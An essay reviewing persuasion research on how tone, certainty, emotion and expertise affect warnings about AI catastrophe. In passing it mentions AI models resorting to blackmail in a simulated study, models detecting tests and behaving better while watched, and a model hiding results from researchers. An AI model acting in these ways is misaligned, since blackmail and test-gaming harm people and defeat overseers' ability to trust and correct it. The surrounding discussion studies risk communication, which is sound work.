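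Powerless language lowered students' ratings of the scanner whether they had 20 seconds or five minutes to study the arguments. On a seven-point scale, they rated it about 4.5 after the plain version and 3.7 after the powerless one. The size of the drop did not differ reliably between the two groups, although under the elaboration likelihood model, style should matter less to people who have time to study the arguments.

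The language worked differently depending on how much time students had. Students with 20 seconds had few thoughts about the arguments in either version, and seem to have judged the scanner by their impression of the speaker. Students with five minutes could have examined the arguments, but the powerless language distracted them. They listed an average of 3.5 thoughts about the arguments after the plain version and only 1.4 after the powerless one, while their thoughts about the speaker rose from 0.7 to 2.9. The distraction also made them criticize the weak arguments less, but not enough to make up for their bad impression of the speaker.

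This is poor evidence against scientists' ordinary caution. The powerless transcript had eight markers for every 100 words, and 30 of the 48 were hesitations such as "um" and "you know", which look much stranger in print than they sound. Only 12 were hedges, so the experiment cannot show what hedges do alone. Experiments in marketing have also found that hedges implying a high likelihood ("probably") or a personal view ("I think") persuade people better than other hedges, because they make the speaker seem surer. A researcher who says "this will probably fail" once and then explains why is speaking very differently from the man with the scanner.

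### Ranges and vague doubt

Scientists often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

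Averaged over the four experiments, giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number (d = −0.15) and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it (d = −0.03). The vague statement lowered trust more, both in the number (d = −0.55) and in its source (d = −0.21). In the experiment on migration figures, a subject on which the British public was divided, the vague statement lowered trust in the number but not in the civil servants responsible for it. People's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

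Readers seemed to notice whether a number was uncertain more than how uncertain it was. When the researchers halved or doubled the width of a range, people thought the number about equally uncertain. How the range was written made some difference. In one experiment, readers trusted a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000 about as much with a range of 17,000 to 215,000 as without one, but less with the equivalent "±99,000". The word "estimated" had no effect, apparently because readers did not take it as a sign of uncertainty.

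The team repeated the test on the BBC's live news site, where 1,531 readers of an article on the labour market answered questions about it. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than did those who saw 3.9% alone, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians behind it just as much.

Warnings are about the future, and people might find doubt about the future more forgivable or more worrying than doubt about the past. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 2,309 people in Britain during the COVID-19 pandemic either how many deaths a day to expect in the coming week or how many there had been in the past week. The forecast was about 591, and some people also saw its range of 371 to 1,081. Giving a range did not lower trust in either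 figure or in the people who produced it, but saying only that there was "some uncertainty" lowered trust in the numbers (d = 0.25).

Kerr and colleagues also ran an experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries, large enough to detect very small effects. Giving a range lowered trust in a hospitalisation figure by 0.15 points out of seven, and a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Admitting uncertainty did not raise trust in either experiment, so the results don't support the idea that candour earns credibility. Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier COVID-19 study in which people who saw a range for future deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number.

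Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala found that experts became more persuasive when they expressed minor doubts about their own opinion, while non-experts became more persuasive when they expressed certainty (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2010). Tormala attributed this to people being intrigued by a mismatch between expertise and certainty. If he is right, doubt works by getting people to pay attention, and it should help an expert only when the arguments are good. The three experiments were on consumers' opinions and involved only minor doubts, so they are weak support for advising scientists to sound unsure about a catastrophe.

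AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarised van der Bles and colleagues' work on its blog. Its *Paper Summary* concludes that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine". That is a fair reading for statistics, but the probability of an AI catastrophe is a different kind of number. Readers can infer from a range of 3.7% to 4.1% that 3.9% is nearly right. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% is giving a personal judgement about something that has never happened, and thinks it probably won't happen. The public could trust such a speaker completely and still be less alarmed than by someone who was sure it would.

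### When a confident speaker is wrong

In all these experiments, the audience had no track record to judge the speaker by. Calibration is the match between how sure speakers are and how often they are right. If a forecaster calls ten events 90% likely and nine of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated. A forecaster who calls ten events 10% likely and sees one happen is also well calibrated.

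Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied what happens when an audience finds a mistake, in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In one of their two experiments, as described in The Psychologist, people judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. When people learned that the witnesses had both been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

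A hypothetical calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a witness claims to be 95% sure, and a listener thinks it equally likely that the witness is well calibrated or is really right only 60% of the time. A well-calibrated witness would make a mistake 5% of the time, and the overconfident one 40% of the time:

40% ÷ 5% = 8

After one mistake, the listener's odds that the witness is overconfident should rise eightfold. Now take a witness who claims to be only 60% sure, and who might be well calibrated or might be guessing and right half the time. The chance of a mistake is 40% if the witness is well calibrated and 50% if the witness is guessing. A mistake therefore raises the odds of guessing by a factor of only 1.25 (50 ÷ 40), which makes it much weaker evidence of overconfidence than the first witness's mistake.

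MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reached a similar conclusion from two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People relied on confidence when they had no better information, and stopped once they could see whether it was justified. This would also explain why a loud voice helped in the television experiments, where listeners knew nothing else about the speaker. After a mistake, confidence can hurt a speaker's credibility.

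### Near-certainty and probability in warnings about AI

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues almost without reservation that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They think this outcome is easy to predict, but not when or how it will happen. Other prominent warnings are stated as probabilities. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton told BBC radio that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades.

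None of the experiments described here used a warning about AI. Comparing these two styles fairly on AI risk would be hard, because "everyone will die" and "there is a 10% chance that everyone will die" differ in what they claim as well as in style. If the first caused more concern, that might be because people understood both correctly. A better experiment would vary the voice and the hedges while keeping the probability the same, then vary the probability while keeping the delivery the same. It would need about 700 people in each group to detect an effect as small as that of the persuasive voices in the first television experiment. Researchers should also tell some participants afterwards that the speaker had been wrong about something, and measure their belief again.

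Until someone runs the experiment, the case for sounding certain rests on studies involving televisions, scanners and witnesses. The reasoning is that a nurse who cannot check an argument uses the speaker's confidence as a guide to whether it is true. The experiments support this, but the effects of voice were small and came from listeners who had no other information to judge by. If the nurse knows that other scientists disagree with the speaker, she has reason to ask whether so much confidence is justified.

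Vague doubt makes a warning less credible, and so does a transcript full of "I guess" and "um", but a numerical range has very little effect. This weakens the case for sounding certain, which also assumes that admitting doubt reduces credibility. Someone who favours certainty could fairly reply that a range around an unemployment figure is very different from a one-in-ten chance of extinction, which the public may hear as a guess.

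Sounding sure also works only if the audience doesn't catch the speaker in a mistake before making up its mind. The mistake need not be about the main claim, since the witnesses in Tenney and colleagues' experiment had been wrong about something other than the accident. So even though nobody can verify a forecast of extinction in advance, errors in smaller claims can still discredit the speaker. Anyone who talks about AI for an hour will make such claims, about what today's models can do or what next year's will do, and critics will check them. Yudkowsky and Soares reduce this danger by not committing to a date, but a speaker who sounds equally sure of everything lacks that protection.

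Even if sounding certain makes people believe a warning more, greater belief may not add much support for action. People insure their houses even though the chance of a fire is far below one in ten. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, far more Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies than were very concerned about human survival. Certainty might matter more for a more drastic demand, such as a complete halt, because people would want to know that the danger justified it. Sounding certain might also leave people feeling that nothing can be done.

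Yudkowsky and Soares can sound certain without misleading anyone, since they state their view about as strongly as they hold it. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% would misrepresent that opinion by sounding equally certain. But the researcher can still speak up, drop the "sort of" and the "I guess", and give the number plainly: "I think there is a one-in-ten chance that this kills everyone, and no company should be allowed to take it."

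## Alarm, hope and calm

Emotional tone is the feeling that a speaker or writer expresses through voice, face, wording and choice of examples. It is separate from both the severity of the claim and the audience's own feelings. For example, a pilot can calmly announce that both engines have failed, but the announcement would still terrify most passengers. Experiments often change tone and severity together, which makes it hard to tell which one affected people's responses.

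### Fear and a way out

A fear appeal is a message meant to frighten people into acting by describing the harm they face if they don't. The standard account of how it works is the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people first judge whether a threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they think it is, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they are able to take it (self-efficacy). If they think both are high, they try to control the danger; otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject or dismissing the message.

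A leaflet on tetanus can direct readers to a vaccine that works and a clinic that is open on Saturdays. A warning about AI has no such remedy. A nurse who hears one at a public meeting could easily sign a petition, but she may doubt that a law would restrain AI companies.

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) concluded that strong fear with high efficacy changed behaviour most, while strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensiveness. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a larger analysis of 248 samples and 27,372 people, supports part of this. It found an average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour of d = 0.29, which means that a randomly chosen person who got the more frightening message would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person who got the less frightening one about 58% of the time. The effect was 0.43 when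 the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it did not, so fear appeals without that statement were weaker but still had an effect.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no kind of message or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired, though individual results varied widely and many were negative. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening brought no clear gain (d = −0.05), but this estimate comes from only 21 samples and has a confidence interval of −0.34 to 0.24.

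These figures are weak evidence about tone of voice, because the experiments mostly compared messages that described more danger with messages that described less. A few also varied the speaker, with mixed results. In a 1975 study by Fukada, a fear appeal without an efficacy statement had an effect of 0.58 from a credible source and −0.19 from one with low credibility. In a smaller 2008 study by de Hoog and colleagues, the less credible source had a slightly larger effect.

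*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) revised the account of efficacy. It covered 158 comparisons, counted only intentions and behaviour, and found an average effect of 0.31, similar to that of the 2015 analysis, which Albarracín also worked on. Fear appeals worked better when they said the remedy was effective (0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that said nothing about it). Telling people they were able to carry out the remedy made no difference (0.29 with the assurance and 0.31 without), whereas the standard account holds that people need both beliefs. However, only one study in the collection had varied the two kinds of statement independently, so the result comes mostly from comparing different studies.

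About 80% of the messages concerned health. Messages about the environment or society, which are closer to a warning about AI, had an average effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. The difference may arise because a person can get tested for cancer but cannot prevent an environmental disaster alone. The 0.06 figure is based on 11 comparisons, and the 2015 analysis found no reliable differences between topics. It is therefore a reason to be cautious about fear appeals on AI, but a weak estimate of their effect.

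Some critics of alarming messages think that constant stories of disaster have led to denial and disengagement on climate change. Most of these experiments cannot test that, because they measured people's reactions on the same day as the message. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Albarracín herself advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

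Frightening messages can also make people angry, especially if they feel that someone is trying to limit their freedom. In the meta-analyses of *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), angrier audiences were less persuaded (a correlation of −0.23). Describing the gains from acting rather than the losses from not acting made no significant difference to anger. So a speaker probably can't avoid angering people just by rewording a threat as an opportunity.

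### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

One experiment compared fear and hope in warnings about AI. The experimenter randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused them or because they escaped human control. The fearful article dealt only with these risks. The hopeful one also described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

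Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised perceived existential risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share choosing 1 was a third of the control group's. The fearful article might have raised perceived risk even more if readers had found it as credible as the others.

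The results for policy were different. Compared with the control group, all three articles raised support for having a federal agency regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.23, so it could easily have missed a smaller advantage for either fear or hope. The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two did.

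People who felt more afraid were more likely to support both policies. The hopeful article seems to have made up for arousing less fear by convincing readers that regulation would work, which fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding about remedies. But its good news about safety work also weakens the case for a pause, and readers who felt more hopeful supported a pause less. The standard account suggests also testing an article that frightens readers about AI and explains how governments could enforce a pause.

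The experimenter assigned the articles but only measured the emotions, so people who already wanted a pause may simply have reported more fear. Each tone had only one article, and the hopeful article contained information that the fearful one lacked. A calm list of safety projects might have raised support for regulation as much as the hopeful one did. The experimenter, a master's student at the time, tested many outcomes without firm predictions and asked readers to treat the results with caution.

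The fearful and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to read more about AI risk or talk to someone about it in the next six months. This was the experiment's closest measure of action, but people often don't act on their intentions.

A writer can also give a warning more emotional force by describing one identifiable victim. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about AI harming such a person raised concern more than stories about statistical victims. Human extinction has no identifiable victims yet, but a warning can begin with people whom AI has already harmed. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) similarly recommends moving from present harms to future catastrophe.

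### Human-like wording and "Doomsday" articles

Warnings about AI often describe it in human terms, as something that thinks, wants or deceives. Critics worry that this exaggerates what AI can do and makes people more afraid of it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changes readers' views when the facts stay the same. One version of a passage said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

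In the main experiment, 718 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. The human-like wording had almost no effect. On five-point scales, the two versions differed by only about 0.03 points in how much they changed readers' views on losing control of AI, the value of safety testing and AI's effect on society. For each outcome, the data were seven or eight times as likely under no effect as under an effect of the kind the researchers thought plausible. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could still build up over years of reading.

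Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet, which the researchers included to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic study in which AI models resorted to blackmail in a simulation. Readers' average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85.

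Hou and colleagues call the packet's effect substantial, and the statistical evidence that views changed is very strong. But the larger fall, 0.40 points, is only a tenth of the scale's range. The researchers had planned their analysis around an eighth of the range as a small but meaningful effect.

The packet probably reduced confidence in safety testing by more than the measured fall. The two surveys asked different questions about testing, and scores in the other groups rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points between them. Compared with those groups, the Doomsday readers' confidence fell by about 0.45 to 0.59 points.

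The questions about losing control also changed. The later ones were more extreme, such as whether people might become unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell in every group, by 0.14 points among the Doomsday readers and by 0.29 to 0.75 among the others. The before-and-after comparison was inconclusive, but the smaller drop among the Doomsday readers suggests that the packet may have strengthened belief in the central claim of the AI risk argument.

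These results don't isolate the effect of emotional tone, because the Doomsday articles also contained different facts and arguments from the others. A dry summary of the blackmail study might have changed views just as much. Still, the alarming content changed people's views after one sitting, while wording that made AI sound more human did not.

### Emotional posts about AI

The claim that strong negative emotion improves people's views of AI goes back to *Expertise and emotion* (2025), in which Liu, Jiang and colleagues showed 102 students in China 24 invented posts critical of AI from the social network Weibo. Half the posts were strongly emotional and half were milder. After the strongly emotional posts, students rated AI as more useful (4.83 compared with 4.52 on a seven-point scale) and slightly easier to use (3.95 compared with 3.79).

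The emotional posts led to higher ratings of AI's usefulness and ease of use than the mild ones, but those ratings don't measure whether students thought AI was safe. The emotional posts also made students more anxious about AI. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is very powerful could reasonably find it both more useful and more frightening. Because every post was negative and there was no neutral comparison, the experiment also cannot show that angry criticism improved anyone's opinion of AI.

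Liu and colleagues suggest that students distrusted the people who wrote the posts and reacted against them. A simpler explanation is that the emotional posts made AI sound more capable. The two sets of posts had different texts, so the content may have mattered as well as the emotion. People who warn about AI by vividly describing its power risk promoting it as well.

### A scientist in tears

Suppose the researcher at the public meeting starts to cry while describing the test results. The nurse might take the tears as a sign that the researcher really believes the warning, and the engineer might think they show that the researcher can no longer think clearly about the evidence. Both are treating emotion as information about the speaker, as the psychologist Gerben van Kleef's theory of emotions as social information would predict.

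None of the experiments described here tested a visibly distressed scientist. The nearest evidence is a 2019 study by König and Jucks, which Liu and colleagues cite as a sign that emotional language can make scientists seem less trustworthy and their arguments less credible. But a cracking voice is harder to control than word choice, so an audience might forgive it more readily than a paragraph full of words like "horrifying" and "monstrous".

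A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on which interpretation is right. Suppose the nurse thinks it equally likely that the researcher is sincere or is exaggerating to get attention. She expects a sincere warning to be true half the time and an exaggerated one to be true a tenth of the time. Before the tears, the chance that the warning is true is:

(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 30%

She also thinks that 30% of sincere speakers would cry, but only 10% of those who were exaggerating. Tears are then three times as likely from a sincere speaker, and the chance that the researcher is sincere rises from 50% to 75%. The chance that the warning is true rises much less:

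(0.75 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 40%

Now suppose the engineer is right that distress goes with poor judgement, and that sincere scientists who cry are correct only 35% of the time. The tears would then make the researcher seem more honest, but the chance that the warning is true would fall slightly, to about 29%.

The nurse could judge the researcher's tears better if she knew how the researcher usually behaves. The tears suggest that something in these results is unusual if the researcher has calmly presented bad news for 20 years, but the nurse can infer very little from them if the researcher cries at most meetings.

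Staying calm can also make a speaker seem insincere. If a researcher says that everyone in the room may be killed, then asks in the same voice whether there is any coffee left, a listener may wonder whether the researcher believes the warning. People expect pilots and surgeons to stay calm in an emergency because they have a job to do. A researcher could give a similar reason by saying that the news is upsetting but the audience needs a clear account of it.

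A distressed researcher can also explain why they are crying. Listeners stopped using "uh" to predict the next word when they knew of another reason for it, and they might similarly stop treating tears as a sign of poor judgement if they knew the cause. An explanation such as "I'm upset because last week we found that the model had been hiding this from us" also gives the engineer a claim to check.

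## Perceived expertise

Perceived expertise is how much an audience thinks a speaker knows about the subject. For example, a nurse at a public meeting cannot check a researcher's results, so she has to judge whether the researcher is likely to understand them. Perceived expertise is one of the two main parts of source credibility, which *The continued influence effect and situation models* defines as a source's perceived willingness and capability to give reliable information in a specific context. Expertise corresponds to capability, and trustworthiness, the other main part, corresponds to willingness.

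Real expertise is knowledge that makes a person right more often than others about a particular kind of question. A credential, such as a degree, job title or prize, is a sign that an institution once judged a person's knowledge or work. Fame means only that many people know a person's name. The three often go together, but an engineer without a degree who has spent two years testing AI models may know more about how they behave in tests than a celebrated professor who has never run such a test. Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize gave him a credential and made him more famous, but it didn't add to his knowledge of the dangers of AI.

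### When credibility matters most

*The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 datasets on 4,502 people who received a message from either a credible or a non-credible source. Immediately afterwards, the credible sources were more persuasive by d = 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the statistical model. After an average of about two weeks, the difference had shrunk to 0.21 or 0.23.

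The advantage of a credible source depended on what people thought and knew beforehand:

| Audience | Effect at once (d) | Effect later (d) |
|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

With an effect of 0.75, a randomly chosen person given the credible source is more persuaded than a randomly chosen person from the other condition about 70% of the time. With an effect of 0.24, this happens about 57% of the time.

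The elaboration likelihood model predicts that people who know little about a subject will rely more on the source. Kumkale and colleagues found this only among people who had no opinion on the subject. Among people who already had one, neither knowledge nor a personal stake reliably changed how much they relied on the source. Kumkale and colleagues' explanation is that people treat their existing opinions as a better guide than the speaker's credibility.

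The largest effect also quickly lost about half its size, though repeating the message slowed the loss. Among people with no prior opinion, the credible source's advantage fell from 0.78 to 0.27 if they received the message once, but only from 0.53 to 0.37 if they received it several times.

These comparisons are between different experiments, and the researchers inferred people's opinions and knowledge mainly from the topic. For example, they assumed that people had no opinion about a fictitious product or a dispute between two unfamiliar countries. The analysis also treats credibility as a single quality, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of perceived expertise. In an experiment described in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, readers changed their attitudes to superfoods more when an article seemed to come from the website of the German broadsheet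 *Süddeutsche Zeitung* than when it seemed to come from the website of the tabloid *Bild*. They may have thought the broadsheet was better informed, more honest, or both.

Most Americans already have some opinion of AI, so a speaker's credentials may do little to change how worried they are in general. Credentials probably matter more for a claim that is new to the audience, such as the researcher's claim that AI models can detect a test and behave better during it.

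### Remembering the message but not the source

A message from a source that people distrust can become more persuasive over time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Carl Hovland and colleagues reported it in 1949, after studying American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film during the Second World War. The film influenced the soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

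Hovland first thought people forgot the source. Later experiments showed they could still remember it, so he suggested instead that they stopped connecting it with the message. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues proposed in 1988 that the message and the doubts about its source both lose influence, but at different rates. In their 17 experiments, the sleeper effect appeared mostly when people learned about the source after the message.

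*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets, most of them from university students. On average, people who had reason to discount a message moved towards it by d = 0.08 over time, the same amount as people who had received no message. The gap between credible and discredited sources narrowed mainly because the credible ones lost influence (d = −0.21). A real sleeper effect, of about d = 0.25, appeared when people learned of the source's poor credibility only after the message and were able and motivated to think about the arguments.

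For example, someone might read an anonymous essay predicting an AI catastrophe, find it convincing, and then dismiss it after learning that the writer has no technical background. A month later, the essay's arguments might seem more plausible again. The same could happen with a reassuring article that turns out to have been written by an AI company's publicist.

Reminding people of the source can restore a credible source's advantage after it has faded. In a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, whose results Kumkale and colleagues include, the advantage fell from 0.35 to 0.02 after three weeks, but it was 0.75 among people the experimenters reminded of the source. Both later figures are imprecise because each comparison had fewer than 100 people.

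Messages from credible sources were also no more persuasive than messages with no stated source. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that people assumed a source was credible unless told otherwise. If so, these effects mostly reflect the harm from a bad reputation, and an expert may gain little over a speaker the audience has no reason to doubt.

### A scientist or a journalist on AI and the environment

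Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the source of a warning about a harm from AI. They preregistered the experiment and analysed answers from 2,142 Americans, a sample meant to be nationally representative. Four groups of about 430 people each read a short text of good or bad news, credited to either a scientist's work or a news article. A control group read nothing about AI.

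The good news was that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with energy policies and low-carbon power. The bad news was that adding AI to every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland uses. The scientist and news versions differed only in a few words of attribution and the page they linked to.

Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives the change in the average answer compared with the control group:

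| Text and outcome | Scientist | News article |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news: AI will be good for the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| Bad news: AI will be good for humanity | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Bad news: support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| Good news: AI will be good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Good news: support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +14.5 | +16.4 |

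The news changed beliefs a great deal, but it made almost no difference whether a scientist or an article delivered it. Bad news from the scientist significantly raised support for regulation and the same news from the article did not, but the gap between the two was too small to count as a messenger effect. The messenger mattered only for people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, which good news from a scientist raised by about nine points more than good news from an article (p = 0.036). The experiment measured 14 outcomes, each after good news and after bad, so one result like that could easily occur by chance. A sentence in the paper's discussion says that the messenger generally did matter, but it contradicts the results and is probably missing a "not".

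The lack of a difference is surprising because Americans in the control group rated their trust in scientists at 74 out of 100 and their trust in the news media at 47. Readers may have assumed that the news article was reporting scientists' work, which would make the two sources nearly equivalent. They also had specific figures to judge by, and may have paid little attention to a few words of attribution. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.20 between two groups, so it could have missed a smaller one.

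Expert sources seem to matter more for vaccines. *Communication Strategies to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination Intention*, a review of 61 studies, concluded that the source influenced people's intentions more consistently than the message's framing did, and that experts and general practitioners were especially important. But people are used to taking a doctor's advice about their own bodies, and few have anyone comparable to consult about AI.

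The result probably applies to other concrete, quantifiable harms from AI, such as job losses. It is much weaker evidence about extinction warnings. A reader can picture Ireland's electricity consumption, but a forecast that people will lose control of AI includes no such measurement, so the reader has less to judge it by apart from the speaker. News articles are also a respectable source, so an extinction warning from a scientist might be no more persuasive than one from a newspaper but still much more persuasive than one from a stranger on social media.

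### An expert's word or an explanation

Experts can ask an audience to accept their conclusion or explain how they reached it. *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust* (Kim, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Missouri, compared these approaches with 1,435 people. Most read an article predicting that rising seas would flood Miami Beach almost daily by the end of the century. One version relied on authority, citing NASA and other scientific bodies and quoting scientists who said that experts agreed. The other explained why warmer water expands, how tide gauges and satellites measure sea level, and how computer models turn those measurements into forecasts. A control group read about Nobel Prize winners.

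Readers of the explanation believed the prediction slightly more than readers of the expert testimony did, by 0.20 points on a seven-point scale (d of about 0.13). The difference was 0.31 points among people with relatively low trust in scientists and disappeared among people with high trust. Low trust here means one standard deviation below the average, which was still just above the middle of the trust scale, so the result may not apply to people who strongly distrust scientists.

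Readers did not find the explanation significantly more credible than the testimony. Kim's analysis suggests that the explanation worked because readers felt less pressured by it and were less likely to say the article had tried to manipulate them or make a decision for them. But Kim only measured those feelings, so people who already believed the prediction may have objected less to the article.

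Both versions increased belief in the prediction that Miami Beach will flood, but neither raised support for climate policies above the control group's level.

Kim also attributed half the climate articles to a climate scientist with a doctorate, whose name and photograph appeared with the text, and the other half to ChatGPT. Nearly all readers noticed the attribution, but it made no significant difference to belief or policy support. Like Brodeur and colleagues' result, this suggests that a byline has little effect when the text gives readers something else to judge by.

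Readers of the explanation had not seen the measurements and had to trust the article's description of them. But they learned what kind of evidence the prediction was based on, and a speaker can give listeners the same information about AI. The researcher at the public meeting could say that leading scientists are alarmed by the test results, or could describe a test, the signs the model picked up, and what it did once the testers removed them. Kim's result slightly favours describing the test, especially to listeners who are wary of scientists. However, Kim used only one article of each kind, on a subject with a simpler mechanism.

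### The 2023 statement on extinction

Speakers can also combine their authority by signing a joint warning. In May 2023, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published the statement, and several hundred other people signed it, including professors of computer science, philosophers and Bill Gates.

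The sentence gives no probability, date or policy, so it was easy to sign. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could agree with it as readily as someone who put it at 50%. The list shows that many prominent people took the risk seriously, but not that they agreed on its size. It also doesn't show how many experts would have refused to sign. The signatures weren't independent evidence either, because many signatories had read the same arguments and talked to one another.

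In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement on AI and 26% disagreed. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up with a new sample, 31.2% of whom disagreed and explained why. The most common reason, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change. Younger people gave this reason more often (43%) than older people (28%). Respondents also said that AI would not cause extinction (23%) and that it was not a threat yet (22%). One person recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed.

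Smaller groups said that people would always control AI (9%), that it had benefits (9%), or that it could not do such harm, often because it had no feelings (5%). Another 3% compared the idea to science fiction.

None of these common reasons was that the signatories lacked expertise. Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities thinks this comparison may have provoked disagreement even among people who would support action on AI. Knowing how neural networks work does not qualify anyone to rank AI against climate change, so people could reasonably trust the signatories' judgment about the danger of AI and still reject the ranking.

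The survey cannot show how much the famous names helped, because Rethink Priorities did not compare people who knew who had signed with people who didn't. The answers are also from 2023, when one respondent doubted the danger because Siri could not reliably take dictation. The objection that AI is not dangerous yet is the one most likely to have weakened since then.

### When the experts disagree

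Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, gave the earlier estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Bengio now devotes much of his research to preventing a catastrophe. LeCun, who did not sign the 2023 statement, thinks such fears are badly mistaken. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, that an intelligent machine would not necessarily want to dominate anyone, and that engineers will make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet engines.

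The three laureates won the same award for the same body of work, so the nurse cannot use their credentials to decide whom to believe. If she already has an opinion, she can find a laureate who shares it.

People who have spent their careers building neural networks should know more than most about whether current methods can produce machines that outperform humans, and how far training can control what those machines do. But their expertise does not extend to questions about institutions, such as whether companies would ignore signs of danger, whether governments would intervene, and whether people could switch off a system they had come to depend on. Similarly, a physicist who designs a nuclear weapon knows what it would do to a city, but has no special knowledge of whether a government will use it.

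Forecasting is also a skill, and people improve at it by finding out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain learns the result the next day. Researchers get similar feedback when they predict whether a network will learn to recognise speech, but nobody has had it for predictions of AI catastrophes. The laureates' warnings can still be useful, since an engineer can often see how a bridge might fail before any such bridge has fallen. Hinton draws on his knowledge of neural networks when he describes how a system could escape control, but his estimate of 10% to 20% also depends on how companies and governments will behave, and he has much less of an advantage over other people in predicting that.

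One response to a split is to average the experts' estimates. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and another, equally qualified, at 0.01%. The simple average is:

(15% + 0.01%) ÷ 2 ≈ 7.5%

The sceptic hardly affects this average, which would stay at about 7.5% if the second estimate were a hundred times smaller. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds by multiplying them together and taking the square root, which gives more weight to an estimate close to zero:

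√(0.1765 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0042, or about 0.4%

The two answers differ by a factor of about 18, and the nurse has no simple way to choose between the methods. An alarmed person can say that even 0.4% is far too high a chance of killing everyone. A sceptic can reply that neither number comes from a record of correct forecasts, and that the average of two guesses is still a guess.

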